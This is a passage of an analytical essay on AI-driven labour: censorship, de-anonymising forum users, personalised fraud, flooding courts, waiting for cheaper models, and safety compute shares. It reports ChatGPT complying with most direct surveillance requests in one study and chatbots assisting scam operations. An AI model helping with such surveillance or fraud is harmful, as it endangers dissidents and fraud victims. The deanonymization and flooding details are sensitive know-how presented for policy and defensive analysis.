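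China's internet companies relied on human reviewers to censor content until there was too much to review. Now AI makes the first pass and people judge ambiguous cases. But in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, Hong Kong activist Law (2026) points out that repression leaves the AI with fewer examples of dissent to learn from, because people censor themselves or use coded language. Protesters against Covid-19 restrictions held up blank sheets of paper, which had no words for a text filter to detect. Law says it is unclear whether AI has made censorship cheaper overall.

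Coded language may become less effective for evading censorship. A keyword filter misses a new pun, but a language model can often work it out from context. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) quotes researcher Xiao Qiang, who expects models trained on censors' instructions to make information control more efficient and more precise.

### Identifying anonymous writers

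Many people who write online under a false name have been safe mainly because finding them would take a skilled investigator hours. Lermen, Paleka and colleagues tested whether AI agents could identify them in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026). They took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles, and removed the links and other direct identifiers. The agents correctly named 226 of the users (67%), named 25 wrongly and made no guess for nearly all the others.

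Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. If an investigator took four hours per account at $50 an hour, a thousand accounts would cost $200,000, compared with $1,000 to $4,000 for the agents.

These accounts were easier than most, because people who link to their LinkedIn profiles aren't trying to hide. Lermen and colleagues expect success to be lower on truly anonymous accounts, but see no reason for wrong guesses to become more common. Even so, the names would become less reliable, because wrong guesses would make up a larger share of them:

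| Share of accounts correctly named | Right names per 1,000 accounts | Wrong names | Share of names that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67%, as in the test | 669 | 74 | 10% |
| 25% | 250 | 74 | 23% |
| 10% | 100 | 74 | 43% |

An attacker could reduce the errors by having the agents guess less often, but a careless one might harass or arrest dozens of people for things they never wrote.

Accounts are also harder to match when there are more candidates. In a related test, language models found 68% of the matching accounts among 1,000 candidates and 55% among 89,000, with one answer in ten wrong. Lermen and colleagues project that they would find about 27% among 100 million. People who write less are much harder to match. Among film fans on Reddit, the models matched 3% of those who had mentioned one film in both sets of posts, and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

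### A different lie for each victim

Suppose one target in 500 falls for a fraud and pays $1,000. Each target is then worth $2 on average. If it takes $5 of labour to study each target and write a convincing message, the fraudster loses money, so he sends everyone the same message or concentrates on the rich. If the labour costs two cents, he can profit from writing to everyone individually, as long as his other costs stay below $1.98 per target.

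Those other costs are still considerable. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating agency, probably run from Cambodia, that targeted young Indonesian men. A chatbot posed as a receptionist and made the first contact. Human operators then took over with help from ChatGPT, which also wrote daily reports on how much the scammers thought they could still get from each victim. OpenAI thinks the operation probably defrauded hundreds of people a month. But it needed paid advertisements, several departments of staff, and bank accounts or digital wallets to receive the money.

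AI could also make private information more dangerous. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) describes an experiment in which a model read emails from 150 employees of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001, and looked for things each person would not want revealed. Some findings required combining clues from many messages. In another experiment, cheap models could process the data for $60 to $100. A thief with a million stolen mailboxes could once exploit only a few of them individually, but reading them is no longer the main obstacle.

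Potential victims can use the same AI tools as scammers. OpenAI says people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it to run them (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*). That ratio doesn't show whether AI helps scammers or victims more, because one request from a scammer can produce a message for thousands of people, and a victim who trusts the sender has no reason to check the message with ChatGPT.

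### Flooding courts, agencies and journals

Sending submissions in bulk was already cheap before language models. In 2017, America's Federal Communications Commission received over 22 million comments on its internet rules, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. One college student had sent more than 7 million. But mass-produced comments tended to repeat the same phrases, which helped investigators group them. A language model could write a million different 500-word letters for about $420 at the small-model price. Reading them at two minutes each would take people 33,000 hours.

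An agency can use AI to sort the letters for about as little as it costs to write them. This deals with the volume, but the agency can't tell from the text alone whether a real person sent a letter.

A flood of messages does the most damage when the recipient has to review each one, as a complaints department must to avoid missing a real complaint. OpenAI describes an account linked to Chinese police whose user claimed that operators had filed thousands of complaints against the dissident Hui Bo on X. X had restricted his account by late November 2025, although OpenAI couldn't confirm that the complaints were the cause. The same user's unit also claimed 50,000 posts on Western platforms, which readers could ignore, and fewer than 150 of them drew more than 300 shares or comments.

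Courts are even less free to ignore what they receive. Drafting a lawsuit used to take a lawyer hours. A model can now do it for cents, but a judge still has to consider the result. The $405 fee for filing a civil case in an American federal court discourages suits that are unlikely to succeed, but it is less of a deterrent to someone who expects to win thousands of dollars because the other side won't respond. Debt collectors were already profiting from unanswered suits before AI. The Pew Charitable Trusts found that American debt lawsuits rose from under 1.7 million in 1993 to about 4 million in 2013, and that over 70% ended in a default judgment.

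More submissions can also be a good sign. McKenzie notes that AI is unusually good at writing the letter that gets an American bank to investigate a disputed electronic payment. If banks receive ten times as many of these letters, many may come from people with valid complaints who previously didn't know how to make them.

### Which responses have helped?

Limits on submissions are easy to enforce when applicants have verified identities. In 2025 the US National Institutes of Health limited researchers to six grant applications a year, after one had sent more than 40 in a single round. The limit doesn't affect most applicants, since few had ever sent more than six. A similar limit wouldn't work on an anonymous website, where one person can open many accounts.

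Pausing submissions gives reviewers time to prepare. The science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* stopped taking stories in February 2023, after it received about 500 machine-written ones in less than three weeks, and reopened in March. Curl's maintainers also temporarily stopped taking security reports in 2026.

Identity checks have worked poorly as a general remedy. South Korea began requiring large websites to verify their users' identities in 2007, and the share of malicious comments fell by less than one percentage point. Hackers then stole the personal data of 35 million users from one company, and the Constitutional Court struck down the rule in 2012. Identity checks might work better against fake accounts than against rude people, but they also remove the anonymity that AI already threatens by making people easier to identify.

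AI triage can be unfair if it tries to detect machine writing. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford tested seven detectors, which wrongly flagged an average of 61% of essays by non-native English speakers as AI-written. Newer detectors may be better, but honest people increasingly use AI to write, so AI use is becoming a worse guide to whether a submission deserves attention. Sorting submissions by content and checking their claims is more useful.

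Refusals by AI models do little to prevent misuse. In *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026), ChatGPT complied with 33 of 55 direct requests for help with surveillance. When ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese police plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, the campaign apparently went ahead without its help. Platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days, by the user's count, and OpenAI found that the remaining posts attracted hardly any readers.

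Companies can also refuse customers. Anthropic lost a US government contract in a dispute over using its models for surveillance of Americans, according to The Hill's *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026). An OpenAI researcher writes in Windows on Theory's *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026) that his company and the Pentagon explicitly agreed to rule out domestic mass surveillance, including the analysis of commercially bought data. Dwarkesh supports such limits but thinks they will only delay mass surveillance, because a government will soon be able to use freely available models good enough to describe a camera feed.

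Laws could limit the data instead. *AI Surveillance and Social Progress* (Schneier and Penney, 2026) proposes bans on facial recognition and restrictions on how long organisations may keep data. Once a company has deleted a recording, nobody can search it, however easy searching becomes.

### When does attack gain more than defence?

An attacker needs only one weakness that the defender hasn't fixed. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and an attacker has an even chance of finding each one. If the defender repairs 95, the attacker still has a 97% chance of finding at least one of the other five. Repairing 99 reduces this to 50%. Most of the protection comes from the last few repairs, which are often the hardest.

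This assumes that the two sides search independently. If they use the same model, they will tend to find the same flaws, so a defender who searches and repairs first may leave the attacker very few to exploit. This overlap is a disadvantage when one search is supposed to check the other, but here it helps the defender. Defenders also have the source code and records of past attacks, and they can protect every user with a single update. They lose these advantages if the repairs are late, as many are when maintainers are overloaded.

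Fraud is harder to defend against because nobody can send out an update that teaches everyone to recognise a new scam. A fraudster who fails to convince someone also loses only a few cents, while a bank that wrongly blocks a payment may leave a customer unable to pay the rent. Extra labour therefore helps attackers most where each victim needs separate protection and failed attempts cost almost nothing. It helps defenders most where they can protect everyone with one repair before the attack.

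Charles Jones argues that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up its risks. In the harmonic case used earlier, making one of two steps 100 times better roughly doubles output, while making it 100 times worse cuts output by 98%. He gives the example of an AI with superhuman programming skills helping someone hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. Such an attack could come long before any large economic gains, since Jones expects AI's effect on growth to be modest for a decade or two, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026).

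But attackers have weak links too. Fraudsters gain nothing from even a perfect message if they can't receive the money, so closing the accounts they use may prevent more fraud than filtering their messages. Backups also make a system less fragile. If shops can take payments through two independent networks, an attacker has to disable both to stop payments.

### Power without many willing people

Governments have always needed many people to enforce unpopular rules, and those people could refuse. Dwarkesh gives the example of the East German border guards who wouldn't shoot at the crowds in 1989. If obedient machines enforced the rules, a ruler would need to persuade far fewer people. Dwarkesh thinks AI gives everyone more power over whatever they already control, which favours governments because they already control the police and the army.

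Large staffs also make secrets hard to keep. Suppose each person in an illegal programme has a 1% chance of exposing it in a given year. With 300 people, there is a 95% chance that at least one will expose it that year, compared with 9.6% for ten people. The investigation of Unit 8200 relied on 11 sources from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence.

So far, AI has reduced the need for people much more in monitoring than in enforcement. The user linked to Chinese police claimed that one province had 300 operators working on online influence, in addition to AI for monitoring and profiling. The same user described officers interrogating suspects and putting up posters near the homes of critics' relatives. A state that can identify 100,000 dissidents in a day still can't arrest them all. It may not need to, because, as Schneier points out, people tend to censor themselves when they think someone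 is listening.

Forethought warns that better tools for coordination could also help small groups take power and keep it, to everyone else's detriment. A dozen conspirators could find an agreement that suits them all by using the same AI agents that honest negotiators use. With tools for making binding commitments, a group could also make threats that it can't withdraw, and others might then race to do the same.

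Forethought also suggests that AI could make monitoring less intrusive by revealing only what people have agreed to reveal. Suppose several countries agree to stop laboratories from making certain dangerous viruses. A human inspector who read every order for synthetic DNA would also learn companies' trade secrets. An AI inspector could read the same orders, report only those that match an agreed list, and delete the rest.

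For this to work, all sides would have to examine the inspector's software, confirm that nobody had changed it, and make sure no other copy of the orders could be searched. Countries negotiating a treaty can insist on those conditions before they hand over any data. People whose government already holds their phone calls have much less bargaining power, because officials can run a new search of the archive without asking anyone's permission.

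## When is it better to wait for cheaper labour, and what should be prepared first?

Los Angeles County hired a contractor for a seven-year search of its deeds for racial covenants, while Santa Clara County's model did a similar job in six days. Anyone who plans a large amount of reading, checking or research now risks having a much cheaper method appear before they finish. Forethought advises postponing such work where waiting is realistic, and doing something else in the meantime. But prices may keep falling for years, so waiting for each new drop could delay a project indefinitely.

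### The best time to start

*The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, 1999) works out when a scientist with a fixed budget should buy a computer, assuming a form of Moore's law in which the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months. If a calculation is long enough, the scientist finishes sooner by waiting to buy a faster machine.

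Suppose a job would take *W* years at today's speed, and speed grows at a continuous rate *r*. After a delay of *s* years, machines are *e*^(*rs*) times as fast. If the job then runs at that speed to the end, it finishes after

*s* + *W* × *e*^(−*rs*)

years. A slightly longer wait postpones the start but shortens the run. The two effects balance when *s* = ln(*rW*)/*r*, which is the best delay. The run itself then takes 1/*r* years, however big the job is. A job that would take less than 1/*r* years today should start at once.

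With Moore's law, 1/*r* is 26 months. A job that would take 41 months if started immediately should wait 12 months. Gottbrath and colleagues consider that year of waiting productive, because the job will then finish about three months earlier.

If speed doubles every nine months, roughly as fast as the world's computing power for AI has been growing, *r* is 0.92 a year and the threshold falls to 13 months. A five-year job should then start after about 1.7 years, and it would finish about 2.7 years from now.

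The right value of *r* is uncertain, though. For someone with a fixed budget and work that divides well, a lower price has the same effect as a higher speed. If the price falls 13-fold a year, as Roodman and Bye measured, even a five-month job is worth delaying slightly. But if the cost of a completed task has stopped falling, as Zhu found, there is no reason to wait.

The trend could also end. *Simulations* (2012), which makes the same calculation, points out that Moore's law is an extrapolation that will fail at some point. If speed doubled only every 18 months, someone who waited 1.7 years would finish the five-year job after four years, including the wait, which is almost as early as possible at that rate. If speed stopped growing, they would finish after 6.7 years, 1.7 years later than if they had started immediately.

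### Work that can move to a better model

An astronomer who buys a computer can't exchange it when faster ones appear. *Computational Asteroseismology* describes a parallel computer built to study the vibrations of stars. Soon after it was finished, processor speeds had quadrupled, and a smaller, cheaper machine with 16 processors could have matched it. But by then the original had made the research feasible.

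People who rent AI by the token can usually switch models halfway through a job, so the speed of work keeps growing after they start. The total work done by time *T* is then (*e*^(*rT*) − 1)/*r*, and setting this equal to *W* gives a finishing time of ln(1 + *rW*)/*r*. For the five-year job, that is about 1.9 years. Delaying the start can't make the job finish sooner, because starting early only adds to the work done.

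Waiting still saves money. The table assumes that a year of machine time always costs the same and buys more work each year.

| Plan for a five-year job | Starts after | Finishes after | Machine time paid for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed fixed at the start, no delay | 0 years | 5.0 years | 5.0 years |
| Speed fixed at the start, best delay | 1.7 years | 2.7 years | 1.1 years |
| Can switch models, no delay | 0 years | 1.9 years | 1.9 years |
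| Can switch models, one-year delay | 1.0 year | 2.1 years | 1.1 years |

In the last row, a year's delay cuts the bill by 40% and postpones the result by only three months.

A project's speed is fixed at the start when a laboratory buys its own chips, or when a medical review has to use the same tested model for every record. But a better model can take over at any point when the work consists of separate tasks, such as reading an archive page by page, scanning software, or working through a list of open problems.

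Most of the AI jobs in earlier sections took days or weeks, far less than 13 months. Waiting can save money on such jobs but can't produce the result sooner. Anthropic described a rerun of the Fermat's Last Theorem job, using a newer model, about two months after the first run. A customer who had waited for that model would have needed only a third as many tokens but would have got the proof about two months later.

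Waiting is more attractive when people would have to do the work by hand today. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives the example of searching for possible drugs. If AI soon becomes much better at this, a manual search matters only for the period before it does. Suppose a team begins a five-year search, and after two years an AI system can repeat the whole search in a week. The team's lasting contribution is whatever good its early candidates did in those two years, which could be a great deal for a patient who needed one of them. If the team planned to publish everything at the end, it would have contributed nothing, because no one could have used the candidates by then.

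### Deadlines and early results

Suppose the five-year job has to be ready in three years and can switch models as it goes. If speed doubles every nine months, the job could start as late as 2.6 years from now and cost about a fifth as much as if it started today. But if speed doubles only every 18 months, starting that late would miss the deadline by nine months, while starting today would still meet it. Whether to wait therefore depends on how the saving compares with the harm of being late. A county tidying its records can risk a delay more easily than a health agency preparing for an epidemic.

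Early results can also make later work cheaper or better. For example, part of the saving in the Fermat rerun came from results the first run had already proved.

A small pilot often combines the advantages of starting and waiting. Suppose a project will cost $40,000 if it starts a year from now, and there is a 20% chance that a design flaw would waste all of that. A $5,000 pilot that is certain to reveal such a flaw avoids an average loss of $8,000. It can run during that year without delaying the project.

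A 2014 essay from the Global Priorities Project, a research group, applies similar reasoning to work on existential risk. People are "nearsighted" about the future, so someone who spends a decade on a distant danger may find that it was the wrong danger, or that others would have solved it anyway. This favours doing specific research later. Other work is worth more when it comes early:

- finding out whether the field is heading in the wrong direction
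- learning skills and improving organisations
- recruiting people and raising money, which lead to more work later
- research in which each stage depends on the one before

The essay suggests that specific research done too early could be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later, while work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much if done early. These guesses date from a time when experts thought human-level AI was probably 25 to 35 years away. With much less time left, specific research is less likely to be premature, and money spent on recruitment has fewer years to pay off.

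### What can't wait

The waiting calculation assumes that a job is all thinking. If part of the job is growing cells or negotiating with a regulator, it makes sense to start those slow steps now and leave the reading and analysis for later.

Ajeya Cotra told 80,000 Hours that AI may be able to design better protective equipment and vaccines before it can build the factories to make them. She also thinks a proposal such as a US-China treaty to slow AI development needs years of discussion before governments will seriously consider it.

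Some opportunities will be gone by the time labour is cheaper. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the US and China could agree now that whichever develops superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Each might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's resources to a 20% chance of controlling everything. Once one side has won, it has no reason to sign, however much AI labour is available by then.

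Gathering data is a more ordinary case. Forethought recommends saving researchers' working notes and conversations as well as their finished papers, because future systems could learn from them how the work is done. It also suggests collecting examples of mistakes, to train systems that help people avoid serious errors of judgement. A research group should start saving its notes now, because by 2031 its staff will have forgotten most of what they were thinking in 2026. Gwern found this kind of context laborious to supply after the fact.

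Tests of quality also take time to write, because somebody has to decide what good work looks like. The agents that reduced alignment failures could work alone only because people had already written benchmarks for those failures. Forethought would like similar tests for negotiation tools. A good test gives developers a target and can make training automatic, as it did for AlphaGo, the Go program that improved by playing against itself. A prize for better tests might achieve more than collecting data directly.

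Institutions also have to be willing and able to use the results. MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in March 2025 that American and British civil servants in sensitive jobs couldn't easily use the best models available to the public. They recommend changing procurement rules, arranging confidentiality agreements and training staff in advance. Cotra fears that AI will speed up companies much more than their regulators. Even when the rules allow an institution to use a system, trust can take time to build. A system that forecasts a year ahead needs several years to build a public record of real forecasts, although tests on past events can provide some evidence sooner.

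People who expect to need a lot of AI labour may have to secure compute before demand for it rises. Epoch AI estimates that the best-funded AI developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, but that their share could become much larger within a few years. Cotra suggests that a charitable funder could own chips and rent them out until it needs them, or hold shares in companies such as Nvidia that would gain if compute became expensive.

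Shares have an advantage over chips because the proceeds can buy whatever is best when the funder sells them. Chips bought today keep today's speed, so they miss the later improvements that the waiting calculation relies on. Neither guarantees access to the best models, though. A funder with its own chips would still need an AI company's permission to run the company's latest model on them.

### Should 30% of the field work on this?

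In March 2025 Forethought estimated that "perhaps around 30%" of people working on existential risk should already be making useful AI applications a focus, and thought the right share could easily rise above half by the time these applications became very important.

The argument starts from the claim that the order in which AI gains abilities matters. If AI can design a dangerous virus in June but can't design a good detection system until December, the world is exposed for six months. Bringing the detection system forward by seven months would close the gap. When AI is improving quickly, a few months can matter a lot.

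Forethought also thinks that one person can have more influence by building an application than through direct research, because the application can direct far more labour than that person could do. Many people can contribute at once more easily than in politics, because they don't have to compete for a few important positions. A team can also build a tool without anyone else's agreement, whereas slowing down a dangerous technology usually takes a consensus.

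These arguments don't support 30% specifically, and Forethought doesn't derive the number. It's best read as a claim that far too few people were doing this work in early 2025. The case for preparation is stronger than the case for any exact share, because much of the preparation is useful even if AI improves slowly. Clear documentation and good tests, for example, help a safety team whether people or AI do the work.

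Forethought suggests automating tasks that recur often enough to be worth scaling up, have clear inputs and outputs, and could be done by current or near-future models. It recommends trying AI slightly before it seems worthwhile, because people learn how to reorganise the work by trying.

### How much compute goes to safety?

Cotra thinks the most likely way for AI companies' safety plans to fail is that the companies never move much AI labour from capability research to safety. A company with the equivalent of 100,000 very capable workers might assign only 100 of them to safety. She told 80,000 Hours that the leading companies' plans contain no figures for how much labour would go to safety. She would like the share to rise steadily as models improve, because large companies are bad at sudden changes.

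OpenAI had earlier pledged, in July 2023, to give a new team working on aligning superintelligence a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by then, over four years. It disbanded the team less than a year later, and Jan Leike, one of its leaders, said the team had sometimes struggled to get compute.

Newer figures mostly describe what companies are doing, without committing them to continue. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports the company's estimate for a single week. The 6% is 60 times the share in Cotra's pessimistic example, but she counted workers and Anthropic counted compute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company would expect its figures to change if AI developers coordinated to slow down. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor the figures.

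Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% to its compute costs. This is a large expense, but it goes to monitoring models rather than to research on making the next ones safe.

In November, people outside the companies were still asking for a commitment. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) calls on companies to commit a quarter of their compute to safety once models reach 205 on Epoch AI's capabilities index. GPT-6 Astra scores 169. The 25% comes from nuclear power, where safety often accounts for 20% to 30% of a plant's capital cost. That shows an industry can survive such an expense, but it is little evidence of how much research alignment needs. The post calls 25% obviously not enough.

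A legal minimum would be hard to enforce. Cotra asks who would decide what counts as safety research, and imagines auditors asking each team leader what they are working on. An agreement between companies might break competition law.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) offers a partial answer. Each company would log all its computing jobs, including the model, the user and the number of chip-hours, then classify them and publish the totals. In their example, capability research falls from 66% of compute to 20%. Dean and Larsen think companies could cheat the basic version, but that stronger audits could limit the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points, the error would hardly matter for a cut that large, but for a safety share as small as Anthropic's, a reported 6% could really be zero.

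Extra compute for safety research can be taken from customers or from capability research. Gan (2026) compares the two options in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. Taking it from customers leaves the dates of new capabilities unchanged. Taking it from capability research gives safety researchers more time before each new capability arrives, but the world spends longer at each level of risk and customers wait longer for better models. The better choice depends on how much customers would gain from the finished technology. If they would gain a lot, it is better to take compute from them now than to delay the technology.

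In the model's baseline, safety research paid for by customers and done mostly early lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. If the initial chance is 25%, it falls to 14%. Cutting capability research as well lowers the chance by at most about one more percentage point. These numbers depend on assumptions that nobody can check yet, such as how quickly safety research reduces the danger.

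Among the simple rules Gan tested in the model, committing a share of compute before anyone knows how well safety research will work has little downside, unless that research also makes AI more capable.

### Would useful tools speed up AI itself?

Many people who worry about existential risk would object to anything that brings powerful AI closer. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) answers this objection differently for different tools. A better negotiation assistant, for example, contributes little to AI research. It might attract investment to the industry, but it would also occupy talented people who could otherwise make models more capable, so Forethought expects the net effect on AI progress to be very small.

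Automated research is harder to defend this way, because methods that help agents study safety can also help them study capabilities. Forethought accepts this drawback and weighs it against the benefit of having the tool earlier. That approach is reasonable, but it doesn't settle the decision, because automated safety research is among the most valuable applications on Forethought's list and also among the most likely to speed up AI. Tests that measure a narrow safety skill should carry less of this risk than tools that make agents better researchers in general.

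Another objection is that companies will build anything useful without help. Forethought concedes that it would be hard to bring an important application forward by decades, and that the gain may be only weeks or months for the most obviously profitable ones. But markets can take a year or two to respond, and some tools have no rich customers. Cotra points out that people don't currently spend much of their income on biodefence or moral philosophy. Markets can leave gaps even where customers do exist. Law firms pay well for legal research, yet Stanford's STARA beat commercial tools at comparing state laws.

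Cheap labour can also make early preparation a waste of money. If an agent could assemble a dataset for $100 in 2028, spending $100,000 on it now makes sense only if somebody needs it before then. Forethought therefore favours work that will be slow to automate, such as collecting human judgements or running biological experiments. It also prefers datasets to software written around one model's weaknesses, since the next model may not have those weaknesses. This happened to builders of older machine translation systems when deep learning replaced their methods.
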